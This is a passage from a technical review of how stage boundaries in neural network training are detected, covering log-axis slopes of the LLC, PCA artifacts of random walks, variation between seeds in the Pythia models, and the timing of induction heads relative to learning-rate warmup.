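If a curve is exactly flat at some step, it is flat there on any time axis, because multiplying a slope of zero by the step number still gives zero. Peaks and troughs therefore stay at the same steps. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the LLC has its peak at step 6,500 and its trough at step 8,500 on any axis.

The boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 depend on the choice of time axis, because they are set using a tolerance below which a slope counts as flat. The next table gives the published changes in the LLC as average slopes on both axes.

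| Stage | Steps | LLC change per 1,000 steps | LLC change per unit of $\ln t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +4.0 | +11.4 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.8 | −5.9 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +1.0 | +12.4 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +0.05 | +1.6 |

LM4, the stage in which induction heads form, rises slightly faster than LM2 on a logarithmic axis but only a quarter as fast on a linear one. On a linear axis with a tolerance of 1.5 per 1,000 steps, LM4's average slope would count as flat, so someone using that rule might not separate it from LM5.

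A logarithmic time axis also moves the flattest point of a curve, and moves it further when the plateau is broader. Suppose the ordinary slope of a rising curve is lowest at step 17,000 and grows with the square of the distance from that step, doubling 8,000 steps away. Multiplying the slope by $t$, as the logarithmic axis does, shifts the flattest point to about step 14,600. If the slope instead takes 10,000 steps to double, the multiplied slope rises throughout and the logarithmic plot has no plateau.

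Neither axis is the correct one. The logarithmic axis that Hoogland and colleagues chose gives early and late changes similar weight, but it amplifies noise late in the run. A random fluctuation of 0.5 in the LLC over 500 steps has a slope of 1 per unit of $\ln t$ at step 1,000 and a slope of 40 at step 40,000, which is far steeper than any stage in the table. Smoothing reduces the problem, but the right amount of smoothing differs between early and late in the run.

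In Hoogland and colleagues' repeated runs, all five seeds had the stages LM1 to LM4, but in three of them the procedure split LM5 into further stages. They draw no conclusions from this split because the LLC estimates are very noisy late in training.

A boundary that depends on the axis can still be real. At step 900, the language model begins to rely on information about word positions, so there is evidence of a change besides the slope of the LLC. Without such evidence, a plateau that appears on only one axis is a weak basis for a stage boundary. Studies that place boundaries by slope should repeat the procedure on the other axis and report which boundaries remain.

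### Turning points in projections

Researchers also look for stages in the path that a network takes through weight space or through the space of its possible outputs. These spaces have too many dimensions to plot, so researchers use *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the checkpoints differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Each checkpoint has a coordinate along each direction, and plotting the first two or three coordinates gives a curve. A bend in the curve looks like a moment when training changed course.

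A training path that changes direction gradually at a constant rate still produces turning points in every PCA coordinate after the first. The first coordinate usually follows the overall progress of training. The second must be uncorrelated with the first across the checkpoints, so it can't also rise steadily. The simplest such pattern rises and then falls, with a turning point somewhere in the middle. The third coordinate must be uncorrelated with both and usually turns twice.

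Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for a path with no direction at all. In a random walk, each step is a new random vector. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the distance between two points depends almost entirely on the number of steps between them, by the same right-angle argument as before. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same shape, and PCA gives nearly the same picture. For a walk of $n$ steps, the $k$-th coordinate at step $t$ is

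$$x_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

The second coordinate turns at $n/2$, and the third at $n/3$ and $2n/3$. For a walk as long as a Pythia run, those turns would be at steps 71,500, 47,700 and 95,300. They occur at fixed fractions of the run, so if the same walk stopped halfway, each turn would come at half its original step number.

The $k$-th component accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the total variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A random walk in a space of 10,000 dimensions gives the same shares, so the fact that three components capture most of the movement does not show that training follows a simple, low-dimensional path, although people often interpret it that way. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated such a walk with 1,000 steps, and the observed coordinates mostly differed from the predicted cosines by less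 than the width of the plotted line.

"PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training" tested this on ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. The plotted paths strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first principal component took a larger share of the variance, especially at the end of training. The paper describes the result as a random walk with a large drift, meaning that the network also moved consistently in one direction over long periods. Apart from this drift, the plots can't be used to distinguish learning from random wandering, so the resemblance doesn't show that the network learned nothing.

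They also show why PCA on the weights is a poor way to find stages. Along directions where the loss curves steeply, the gradient soon pulls the weights back. Along flat directions, the weights can drift much further, and after enough steps these directions dominate the first principal components. PCA therefore emphasizes the movements that have the least effect on the loss.

The pull of the gradient creates one more false boundary. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed a random walk in a bowl-shaped loss, which is the one-weight model of learning-rate decay repeated in many dimensions. If each step pulls the weights back by a fraction $\alpha$ of their distance from the minimum, a walk that starts at the minimum first moves away in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. It then stays at a nearly constant distance of

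$$r_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}}$$

measured in step lengths. With $\alpha$ = 0.001, the change comes after roughly 500 steps, at a distance of about 22. A plot of distance from the starting point has two distinct phases, expansion and then a plateau. Yet the walk begins at the lowest possible loss and has nothing to learn. The timing depends only on $\alpha$, the product of the learning rate and the curvature.

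### The first version of the LLC study

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the first version of their study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used PCA alongside the LLC. They applied it to the network's outputs on fixed inputs and treated features of the resulting curves as further evidence for their stage boundaries. For the language model, the first three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance. These shares are very close to the 61%, 15% and 7% of a random walk, so they are not evidence of a simple underlying path.

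Their criterion for a boundary was stricter than a turning point. They called a step a *form* if all three plots of one coordinate against another had either a sharp corner or a local maximum or minimum of curvature at that step, and if the circles that best fit the curves there had matching centres. The cosines of an ideal random walk don't meet this condition. The first two coordinates plotted against each other form a parabola that bends most sharply at $n/2$, but the plot of the first against the third is momentarily straight at that step. So a pure random walk would not produce a form by itself, although it could come close with smoothing and judgment by eye.

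The language model had two forms, near steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. A random walk of 50,000 steps with evenly spaced checkpoints turns at about 16,700, 25,000 and 33,300. The form at 17,700 is uncomfortably close to the first of these turns, but the form at 7,000 is not near any of them. If checkpoints are denser early in the run, the artificial turns also come earlier, because PCA weights each checkpoint equally. PCA on outputs also avoids the dominance of flat directions in the weights. The forms are therefore somewhat better evidence than a bend in a weight-space plot, but they are not enough to support a boundary on their own.

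Checkpoint spacing also affects these pictures. Hoogland and colleagues point out that an earlier study of induction heads, by Olsson and colleagues, had found the first of these turns in models of up to 13 billion weights. The turn looked like a sharp point there because Olsson and colleagues plotted only a few checkpoints. A denser grid showed a smooth bend. The later version of the LLC study uses the LLC to divide training into stages, and cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying the loss landscape by reducing its dimensions.

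Hidden Markov models can also divide a smooth path into stages. Suppose a weight statistic rises steadily from 0 to 100 over a run. A five-state model fits it best with averages near 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which places boundaries at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the run. A criterion that rewards good fit may prefer more states, since they follow a slope more closely. In the smallest Pythia model, the last three changes of state came at about steps 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, nearly evenly spaced, as a steady drift would produce. This is only weak evidence of drift, because van der Wal and colleagues standardized each statistic across seeds, which may have removed some of the drift that the seeds share.

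Repeating the analysis on only the first half of the checkpoints is a simple test for both methods. A boundary that comes from the method should move to about half its former step, while a change in the network should stay where it was. Running the same analysis on a simulated random walk, with the same checkpoint spacing and smoothing, shows which features it produces without any learning. Both tests take little computation and need no new checkpoints, but neither can detect a change that began and ended between two saved steps.

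## Variation between random seeds

The usual check on a stage boundary is to retrain the model with another seed. If the boundary reappears at about the same step, it was not due to chance. But the two runs share many settings, and some of those settings can produce a boundary on their own.

### What a new seed changes

In the Pythia runs, a new seed changes the initial weights, the order of the data and the contents of the training sequences. The contents change because the training program shuffles whole documents before joining them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues kept the text collection, settings and code the same in the nine runs they added at each model size.

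*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks which kinds of text contribute most to learning during training, using variants of the 160-million-weight model that change only the initial weights or only the data order. Runs that differed only in their initial weights were highly consistent, with the same broad shifts at similar times. Data order seemed to matter somewhat more.

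Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because a processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the order slightly affects the rounding. In the 12,000-weight networks of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), these rounding differences determined whether the network learned to answer unseen examples correctly for about a sixth of the seeds. Larger networks may be less sensitive because averaging over many weights could damp the effect, but this is an open question.

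Changing the random seed does not change the learning-rate schedule, the batch size, the planned changes of data mixture, the checkpoint grid or the measure. If the end of warmup causes a bend in the loss at step 1,000, the bend will appear there in every seed. The same is true if the distance between consecutive checkpoints levels off at step 2,000 because the number of steps between them stops growing. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence that a boundary is not due to chance, but it is not evidence against an artifact of the schedule or the grid.

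If a boundary appears at almost the same step in runs with different seeds, that is a reason to check the learning-rate schedule. Random batches tend to scatter an event over a range of steps, whereas every run reaches the end of warmup at the same step.

A shared setting can also determine when a real event happens. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studies a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model trains on rewards for its own answers. At high learning rates, the reward suddenly collapses. Three seeds collapsed in the same batch of answers at each of four learning rates, and their average rewards before the collapse agreed to within 0.02. The timing matched because the seeds shared a learning rate. With a learning rate ten times lower, the collapse came in the tenth batch instead of the first.

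In ordinary training, the step at which induction heads emerge can be similar across seeds and still depend on the training settings. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports this step for six combinations of batch size and text length, with three seeds each. The seeds agreed closely within each combination, and one formula based on these two settings predicted the differences between combinations. The emergence of induction heads is a real event, but a study with only one batch size could not have found that its timing depends on batch size, even with twenty seeds.

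### Five seeds and a discontinuity near step 240

Noah Hong and Tao Hong rely on agreement between seeds in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They used five seeds to train a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's text. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters with the model, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

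Between about steps 230 and 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Two statistics of how regularly correct words appear in the text also turned sharply, while the loss stayed smooth. Hong and Hong conclude that these simultaneous changes rule out a metric artifact and reveal an abrupt internal reorganization.

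They don't report the optimizer, learning rate, warmup, decay, batch size or checkpoint spacing, so a reader can't check whether anything scheduled happened between steps 230 and 250. They also use "epoch" and "step" interchangeably, which makes a large difference here. The text has about 1.1 million characters, or roughly 8,600 sequences of 128 characters. With batches of 64 sequences, step 240 would fall in the second pass through the data, when the learning rate could easily still be rising. Epoch 240 would be about step 32,000, long after a typical warmup.

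The agreement among the measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them come from the same generated text and some are nearly the same measure. Hong and Hong cut the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each window, and divide the variance of this count by its mean to get the index of dispersion $D$. Events that occur independently at a low rate follow a Poisson distribution, for which $D = 1$. Now suppose that each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The count has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$, so

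$$D_{\text{correct}} = 1 - p, \qquad D_{\text{incorrect}} = p$$

As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, $D$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong observed this pattern and interpreted it as a sign of reorganization, but a model that learned to spell more words correctly without reorganizing would produce it too.

Their other statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution. In this simple model it also depends almost entirely on $p$. For correct words it is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln(1-p) - p)$, which grows from 0.003 to 0.70 over the same range. Because both statistics depend on $p$, they have to turn at the same step. A brief rise in spelling errors near step 250 would lower $p$ and move $D$ for correct words back toward 1, and Hong and Hong report such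 a reversal.

The curves are averages over the five seeds. A turn only 20 steps wide in an average suggests that the seeds changed at nearly the same time, although one seed with a very large peak could also produce it. The model clearly learned to form longer words, but the study doesn't show whether the change would come at the same step, or as abruptly, with a different learning-rate schedule. Rerunning the five seeds with a longer warmup would help test this.

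### Averages of sharp jumps

Suppose a score is 0 in seed $i$ until step $T_i$ and 1 from then on. The average over $n$ seeds at step $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[T_i \le t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the fraction of seeds that have already jumped, or in other words the cumulative distribution of the jump times. If five seeds jump at steps 800, 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600, the average climbs from 0 to 1 over 800 steps, although every network changed in a single step. The slope of the average depends on how closely the seeds agree. It contains no information about how fast any one of them learned.

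Jump times can vary widely between seeds. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measures how long small networks stay on a plateau before a transition. In one setting, the mean plateau length over three seeds was 10,867 steps, with a standard deviation of 3,349. If plateau lengths are normally distributed, a curve averaged over many such seeds would take about 8,600 steps to climb from 10% to 90% of its final height. Across settings, the standard deviation ranged from 22% to 71% of the mean. These figures cover only settings in which all three seeds made the transition within 50,000 steps, so the true variation is probably larger. Despite this variation, plateaus were longer with more training data at every learning rate that allowed a comparison.

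Averaging over seeds can also create a stage that no network went through. If half the seeds jump from a score of 0 to 1 at step 1,000 and the other half at step 3,000, the average stays at 0.5 for the 2,000 steps in between. A rule for detecting plateaus would count those steps as a stage, even though no seed scored 0.5.

The median has the opposite weakness of hiding how much the seeds disagree. In the example with five seeds, it jumps from 0 to 1 at step 1,200, as sharply as any single run, and it would look the same if the two slowest seeds never jumped. Van der Wal and colleagues plot median test scores with the range that covers the middle half of the seeds, which shows much of the disagreement.

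Plotting each seed separately avoids all of these problems. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) gives another reason to do so. In its experiments on image networks, some training paths were each steady but led to different places in different seeds, so their average would have shown variability that no single run had.

Chen and colleagues plotted the loss, the parsing score and the grammar score separately for their three BERT seeds, but averaged the complexity estimate across them. Its rise between the two onsets could therefore look more gradual than it was in any single run. The onsets were similar enough across seeds that the averaging probably had little effect.

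Researchers with more seeds sometimes shift each curve so that the jumps line up before averaging. This recovers the shape of a typical jump, but it needs a control, because lining up curves of random noise by their largest upward steps also produces an average with a jump.

### Fifty Pythia runs

The PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released, comprise ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights.

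To compare seeds, van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and computed Cohen's $\kappa$ between the answers of each seed and those of seed 0:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the fraction of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the fraction expected by chance. With four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so the peak of about 0.7 near step 1,000 means the models agree on about 78% of questions, and the later level of about 0.5 means they agree on about 63%.

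Agreement between seeds peaks when the models have only just begun to give non-random answers. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models first settle on the same wrong default. At that stage, a model's answers also differ considerably from its answers at the end of training. Seeds can therefore agree closely because they share a simple early strategy, rather than because they have learned the same thing.

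*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the next-word predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds and divides training into four phases. The similarity between seeds hardly changes until step 16, rises sharply until step 256, falls sharply until about step 2,000 and then slowly rises again. The fall begins as the models stop relying on overall word frequencies, and the last phase begins as induction heads form, so at least some of these boundaries mark changes in what the networks compute.

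The timing of the boundaries is less certain. On the Pythia checkpoint grid, a boundary reported at step 16 could fall anywhere between steps 8 and 32. The paper suggests that small learning rates may explain the lack of change before then. With a linear warmup of 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the learning rates of the first 16 steps would add up to only about a tenth of the full rate. The last boundary comes close to the end of warmup. Comparing more seeds could not show whether warmup causes either boundary, since every seed has the same warmup.

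### Transition times and their spreads

Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted the hidden Markov model of Hu and colleagues to statistics of the weights, using five states for every model size. The next table gives the average step at which each state change occurred and its spread across seeds, in thousands of steps.

| Weights | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
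| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million (eight seeds) | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

One passage in their text puts the changes from state 1 to 2 and from state 2 to 3 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but in the table they come between steps 18,000 and 73,000. The table is more reliable because it agrees with their discussion elsewhere, which places both changes between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

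In models with up to 160 million weights, the changes happen at similar steps across seeds. Most spreads are between 600 and 3,500 steps in a run of 143,000, and the smallest are shorter than the 1,000-step gap between checkpoints. All five sizes have the same learning-rate schedule, but the first change comes at different steps in different sizes, so the schedule can't be the only influence on its timing. This argument is limited because each size has its own fitted model, and state 1 may not mean the same thing at 14 million weights as at 160 million.

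At 160 million weights, the measured spread between seeds is zero because checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, but the true times probably agree to within a few hundred steps. If the true times were normally distributed around the middle of the gap with a standard deviation above about 440 steps, all ten seeds would fall in the same gap less than 5% of the time. One possible reason for the agreement is the end of warmup near step 2,000.

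Dating a transition more precisely requires retraining with more closely spaced checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a 14-million-weight Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, because the public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to follow the formation of induction heads. By the same calculation, ten seeds that change state in the same 100-step gap would have to agree to within about 44 steps.

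At 410 million weights, the averages are misleading. The first change of state comes at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, so the times can't be clustered around the average. For instance, six seeds near step 5,000 and two near step 57,000 would give almost exactly these figures, with no seed changing state near step 18,000. The spread is this large even though the table omits the two runs that went wrong.

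### Two runs that went wrong

To find unusual seeds, Van der Wal and colleagues standardized the final accuracy on four tests within each model size and flagged any seed more than two standard deviations from the mean. They flagged two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, which were also the only runs with loss spikes.

A stable run goes through states 0 to 4 in order. The two outlier runs entered state 2 too early, never moved from state 2 to state 3, jumped to state 4 and later fell back to earlier states, with a sharp drop in accuracy. The jump to state 4 followed a rise in the variance of the weights' singular values, and the return to earlier states followed a steep decline in that variance.

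These state changes did occur in the two runs, but a study that had trained only seed 4 might have described them as stages in the development of a 410-million-weight language model. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* likewise found qualitatively different dynamics in seed 3 and attributed them to the failure of the run, not to ordinary variation between seeds.

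The states departed from the normal sequence long before accuracy suffered, which suggests they could serve as a warning. To test this, van der Wal and colleagues predicted each run's final accuracy with a linear regression on the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. The states explained 99% of the variance between seeds at 410 million weights, and 75%, 64%, 41% and 3% at the other sizes, from smallest to largest.

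Ten seeds are too few for most of these percentages to mean much. The five counts always add up to the total number of checkpoints, so the regression has four free inputs and ten data points. Four columns of random numbers would explain an average of 44% (4/9) of the variance. Only the 99% stands out, and it depends heavily on the two failed runs. Predictions from part of a run were also unreliable until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, so the warning came late.

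### Seeds that learn different things

In the Pythia runs, most seeds go through the same changes at slightly different times. In other experiments, seeds end up with different abilities or internal structures, so no single list of stages fits them all.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The cat that can swim will sleep" becomes "Will the cat that can swim sleep?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and gives "Can the cat that swim will sleep?" Both rules fit the training questions, and all 50 seeds scored 100% on new questions of the same kind. On questions where the rules give different answers, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the simpler rule scores 0%.

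Which rule a network learned depended on the data and on the seed. The training set also included statements that the network only had to repeat. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, such as "that can swim" above, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. With a mixture of sentence types, some seeds settled at 100%, some at 0%, and others never settled. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported a transition to the correct rule, no transition, or several transitions back and forth.

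Qin and colleagues measured the instability by saving the network every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. In a run of 300,000 steps, a single jump from 0% to 100% accuracy gives an average change of 0.7 percentage points, while alternating between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint gives 60 points. The measure separates one lasting boundary from repeated swings, though it would miss swings that fit between two checkpoints. The learning rate declined linearly in all the runs, so some may have settled partly because their updates were shrinking.

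Zhao and colleagues found similar splits when they changed model size or the data mixture. For the addition task, they trained 200 seeds at each model size. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped abruptly, but the average accuracy and the share of successful seeds rose mostly gradually. The same pattern appears over training time when seeds jump at different steps.

They also tested a larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million weights. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they made 80 copies of the trained model, gave each different random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies scored near zero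 and the rest scored at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. When the questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

The ordinary training loss did not show the split. It varied smoothly around one value across 80 seeds in the grammar experiments. Models trained from different seeds can therefore have the same loss curve but different abilities, so comparing loss curves is a poor way to check whether a stage recurs.

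Internal structures also vary between seeds. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026), three seeds of one video-generation model developed 15, 81 and 16 specialized attention heads out of 448. Someone who had trained only the first and third seeds would have called the number stable. Every run developed at least a few such heads, so "some heads specialize" is a much safer claim than any particular count. Within a run, the heads began to specialize at different times, from about step 2,000 to beyond step 60,000.

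How similar seeds look also depends on the level of detail examined. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four seeds of a small language model have strikingly similar large-scale structure but differ in details that its researchers did not trace. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) separately checks whether attention heads that help resolve ambiguous words arise at similar times and in similar places across nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model. If the heads arose at similar times but in different places, that would support a shared stage but not a shared mechanism.

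### How much a given number of seeds can show

Suppose a share $q$ of all possible runs lacks some event. The probability that $n$ independent seeds all show it is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ for which this probability is still at least 5% is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the share of runs without the event. Assuming the event times follow a normal distribution, the table also gives a likely range for their true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one.

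| Seeds, all with the event | Share of runs that could lack it | True spread ÷ measured spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | up to 45% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | up to 26% | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 50 | up to 6% | 0.8 to 1.2 |

An event seen in all five seeds of an experiment could still be absent from nearly half of all runs. This uncertainty applies to stages LM1 to LM4 of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, which appeared in all five of their seeds. The 50 seeds that failed to learn the correct question rule support a much stronger conclusion, that at most about 6% of such runs would learn it.

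The bound applies to each claim separately. Attention to syntactic neighbours appeared early in all eight runs (Chen and colleagues' three seeds and the five MultiBERTs runs), which lowers the bound to 31% if the two training recipes are similar enough to pool. The evidence that this structure came before the grammatical ability comes only from the three seeds. If either order were equally likely, all three would show the structure first one time in eight. Chen and colleagues also found that suppressing the structure prevented the ability, which is better evidence for the link than the order in three seeds.

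Researchers who train only a few seeds can also miss failures. Three seeds picked at random from the ten 410-million-weight Pythia seeds would have a 47% chance of including neither outlier, and training at this size would then look stable. With five seeds, the chance is still 22%.

These figures all assume independent seeds under one schedule, one data mixture and one checkpoint grid, and adding seeds tightens the bounds only for that setup. A researcher with enough compute for ten runs will often learn more from five seeds under each of two schedules than from ten under one. The bound for each schedule loosens from 26% to 45%, but the researcher can then check whether the boundary moves when the schedule changes.

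## Experiments that separate the causes, applied to the Pythia models

Near step 1,000 of a Pythia run, the learning-rate warmup is almost over, the gaps between saved checkpoints stop growing, and, according to several studies, induction heads form. Any of the three could cause a stage boundary there. Running more seeds can't show which one did, because every seed uses the same learning-rate schedule and checkpoint steps.

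*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that warmup takes 1% of the 143,000 steps, or 1,430 steps. A single cosine curve then lowers the learning rate, slowly at first, to 10% of its peak. The peak ranges from 0.001 for the three smallest models to 0.0002 for the one with 1.4 billion weights, but the schedule has the same shape for all of them. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. At 2.1 million tokens per step, this corresponds to steps 1,190 to 2,380 of a Pythia run. Warmup ends inside that window, which contains only one checkpoint, at step 2,000.

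### Two explanations for one stretch of training

Van der Wal and colleagues argue that step 1,000 is special because the models acquire important circuits around then. They cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that several kinds of specialized attention heads emerge between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training in Pythia models of all sizes.

They also link the peak in their measure of representational change, the angle between classifiers trained on consecutive checkpoints, to the end of warmup, which they put at about step 2,000. Warmup actually ends at step 1,430, though step 2,000 is the first checkpoint after that.

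In a simple model of the combined effects of the learning-rate schedule and checkpoint spacing, a network's representations change in proportion to the sum of the learning rates over the steps between two checkpoints. The table gives this sum for several pairs of checkpoints, as the equivalent number of steps at the peak rate.

| Checkpoints compared | Steps between them | Summed rate, in full-rate steps |
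|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 256 | 69 |
| 512 and 1,000 | 488 | 258 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 935 |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 and 10,000 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 49,000 and 50,000 | 1,000 | 760 |
| 99,000 and 100,000 | 1,000 | 290 |
| 142,000 and 143,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The sum climbs steeply until about step 2,000, stays level until about step 10,000 and then falls. The measured angle follows roughly the same curve. The match is only approximate because an angle can't exceed 90° and a network may not respond to the learning rate in the same way throughout training. But if a model with no special events reproduces the curve, the curve alone is not evidence of a boundary near step 1,000.

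The table assumes that the measure used all 154 checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues say the angle compares consecutive checkpoints but don't list them, and their accuracy tests used a thinner grid. On that grid, the largest sum would be between steps 3,000 and 13,000, so a peak near step 2,000 fits the full grid better. The choice of grid also affects the later drop in the angle, after step 10,000, because the gaps between checkpoints were equal by then on the full grid but kept growing until step 13,000 on the thinner one.

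### A phase transition in one checkpoint gap

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a transition earlier. It describes each document by two numbers at every layer. The first is the distance between the document's average token and the average of other documents, relative to the spread of tokens within the document. The second is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. Together, the two numbers trace a path through the layers. These paths all ended in one small region in eight trained models, but drifted away from it in most of 156 networks with random weights.

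Song and colleagues then applied this to 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic axis. The share of deep-layer states inside the region rose from almost zero at step 256 to a large majority at step 512. Over the same interval, an "inertia" coefficient, a measure of how far one layer's shift carries over into the next, dropped to about zero. They interpret these changes as a phase transition.

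The Pythia developers saved no checkpoint between those two steps, so "abrupt" here means "within 256 steps", or about 540 million tokens. During that gap the learning rate doubled from 18% to 36% of its peak. The two measures also support each other less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues can reproduce the drop in inertia by averaging the values for the two phases, weighted by the share of states in each. The share of states in one phase is near zero before the gap and high after it, so no checkpoint tests this average halfway through the change, where a test would be most informative.

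The end of warmup can't have caused the jump, because warmup was still running at step 512. The rising learning rate may still have determined when the jump happened. The analysis also covers only one run.

### When induction heads form

To predict how an experiment would affect the step-1,000 boundary, we need to know when induction heads form, and estimates differ widely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites one report that they form at 1 to 3 billion tokens and another that they form at 64 million to 2 billion.

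Its own experiments show why a single token count can't be right. The researchers gave each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. For every attention head, they averaged the attention that tokens in the second copy paid to the token that had followed their first occurrence. They fitted straight segments to the curve of the best head's score over training and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. Across many combinations of batch size and text length, the step of that bend was approximately

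$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in each. Model size made no significant difference. The formula also fitted Pythia models of up to 7 billion weights.

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, which is a third of the 2.5 billion usually quoted. Step 390 falls between the same two checkpoints as the transition that Song and colleagues report, so the released checkpoints can't be used to determine which of the two came first.

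Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, because the first bend marks the start of the rise and the heads take longer to develop fully. The formula may also be less accurate at large batch sizes, since the emergence step in the same experiments changed little once batches exceeded 128 sequences. If batch size had no effect beyond that point, the formula would give about step 840 for Pythia. Induction heads could therefore start forming anywhere from about step 390 to 1,200, which is all before the end of warmup.

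The formula predicts that with a smaller batch, the heads emerge after more steps but fewer tokens. With half as many sequences per batch, they would emerge at step 505 rather than 390, and at 0.53 billion tokens rather than 0.82 billion. If the sequences were half as long instead, the heads would emerge at step 600 and 0.63 billion tokens.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay the emergence of induction heads. The formula agrees with this if one counts tokens, but not if one counts steps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* discusses a similar conflict with a study of an artificial recall task. A longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, but the added distractors make the earlier occurrence harder to find. In ordinary text the two benefits seem to outweigh this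 difficulty, whereas the recall task isolates the difficulty.

Two interventions separate when the heads form from how strong they become. The researchers raised the share of training sequences that contain a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping batch size and text length the same. The score then rose faster but started rising at about the same time. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the copying mechanism, which normally needs two layers, could form within one. One-layer models then acquired an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop, and the transition came earlier than usual in deeper models. The schedule alone therefore doesn't determine when the transition happens, because a mechanism that is easier to build forms sooner.

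### What stays fixed under each cause

Each possible cause ties a boundary to a different quantity, and changing the training setup separates these quantities. The table applies this to Pythia, with the boundary at step 1,200 unless the cause fixes another step. The third column gives the boundary's step in the original run, and the last two give its step after a change to that run.

| Cause | What stays fixed | Original run | Warmup four times as long | Half as many sequences per batch |
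|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of warmup | Fraction of the schedule | 1,430 | 5,720 | 1,430 |
| Learning paced by the learning rate | Cumulative learning rate | 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
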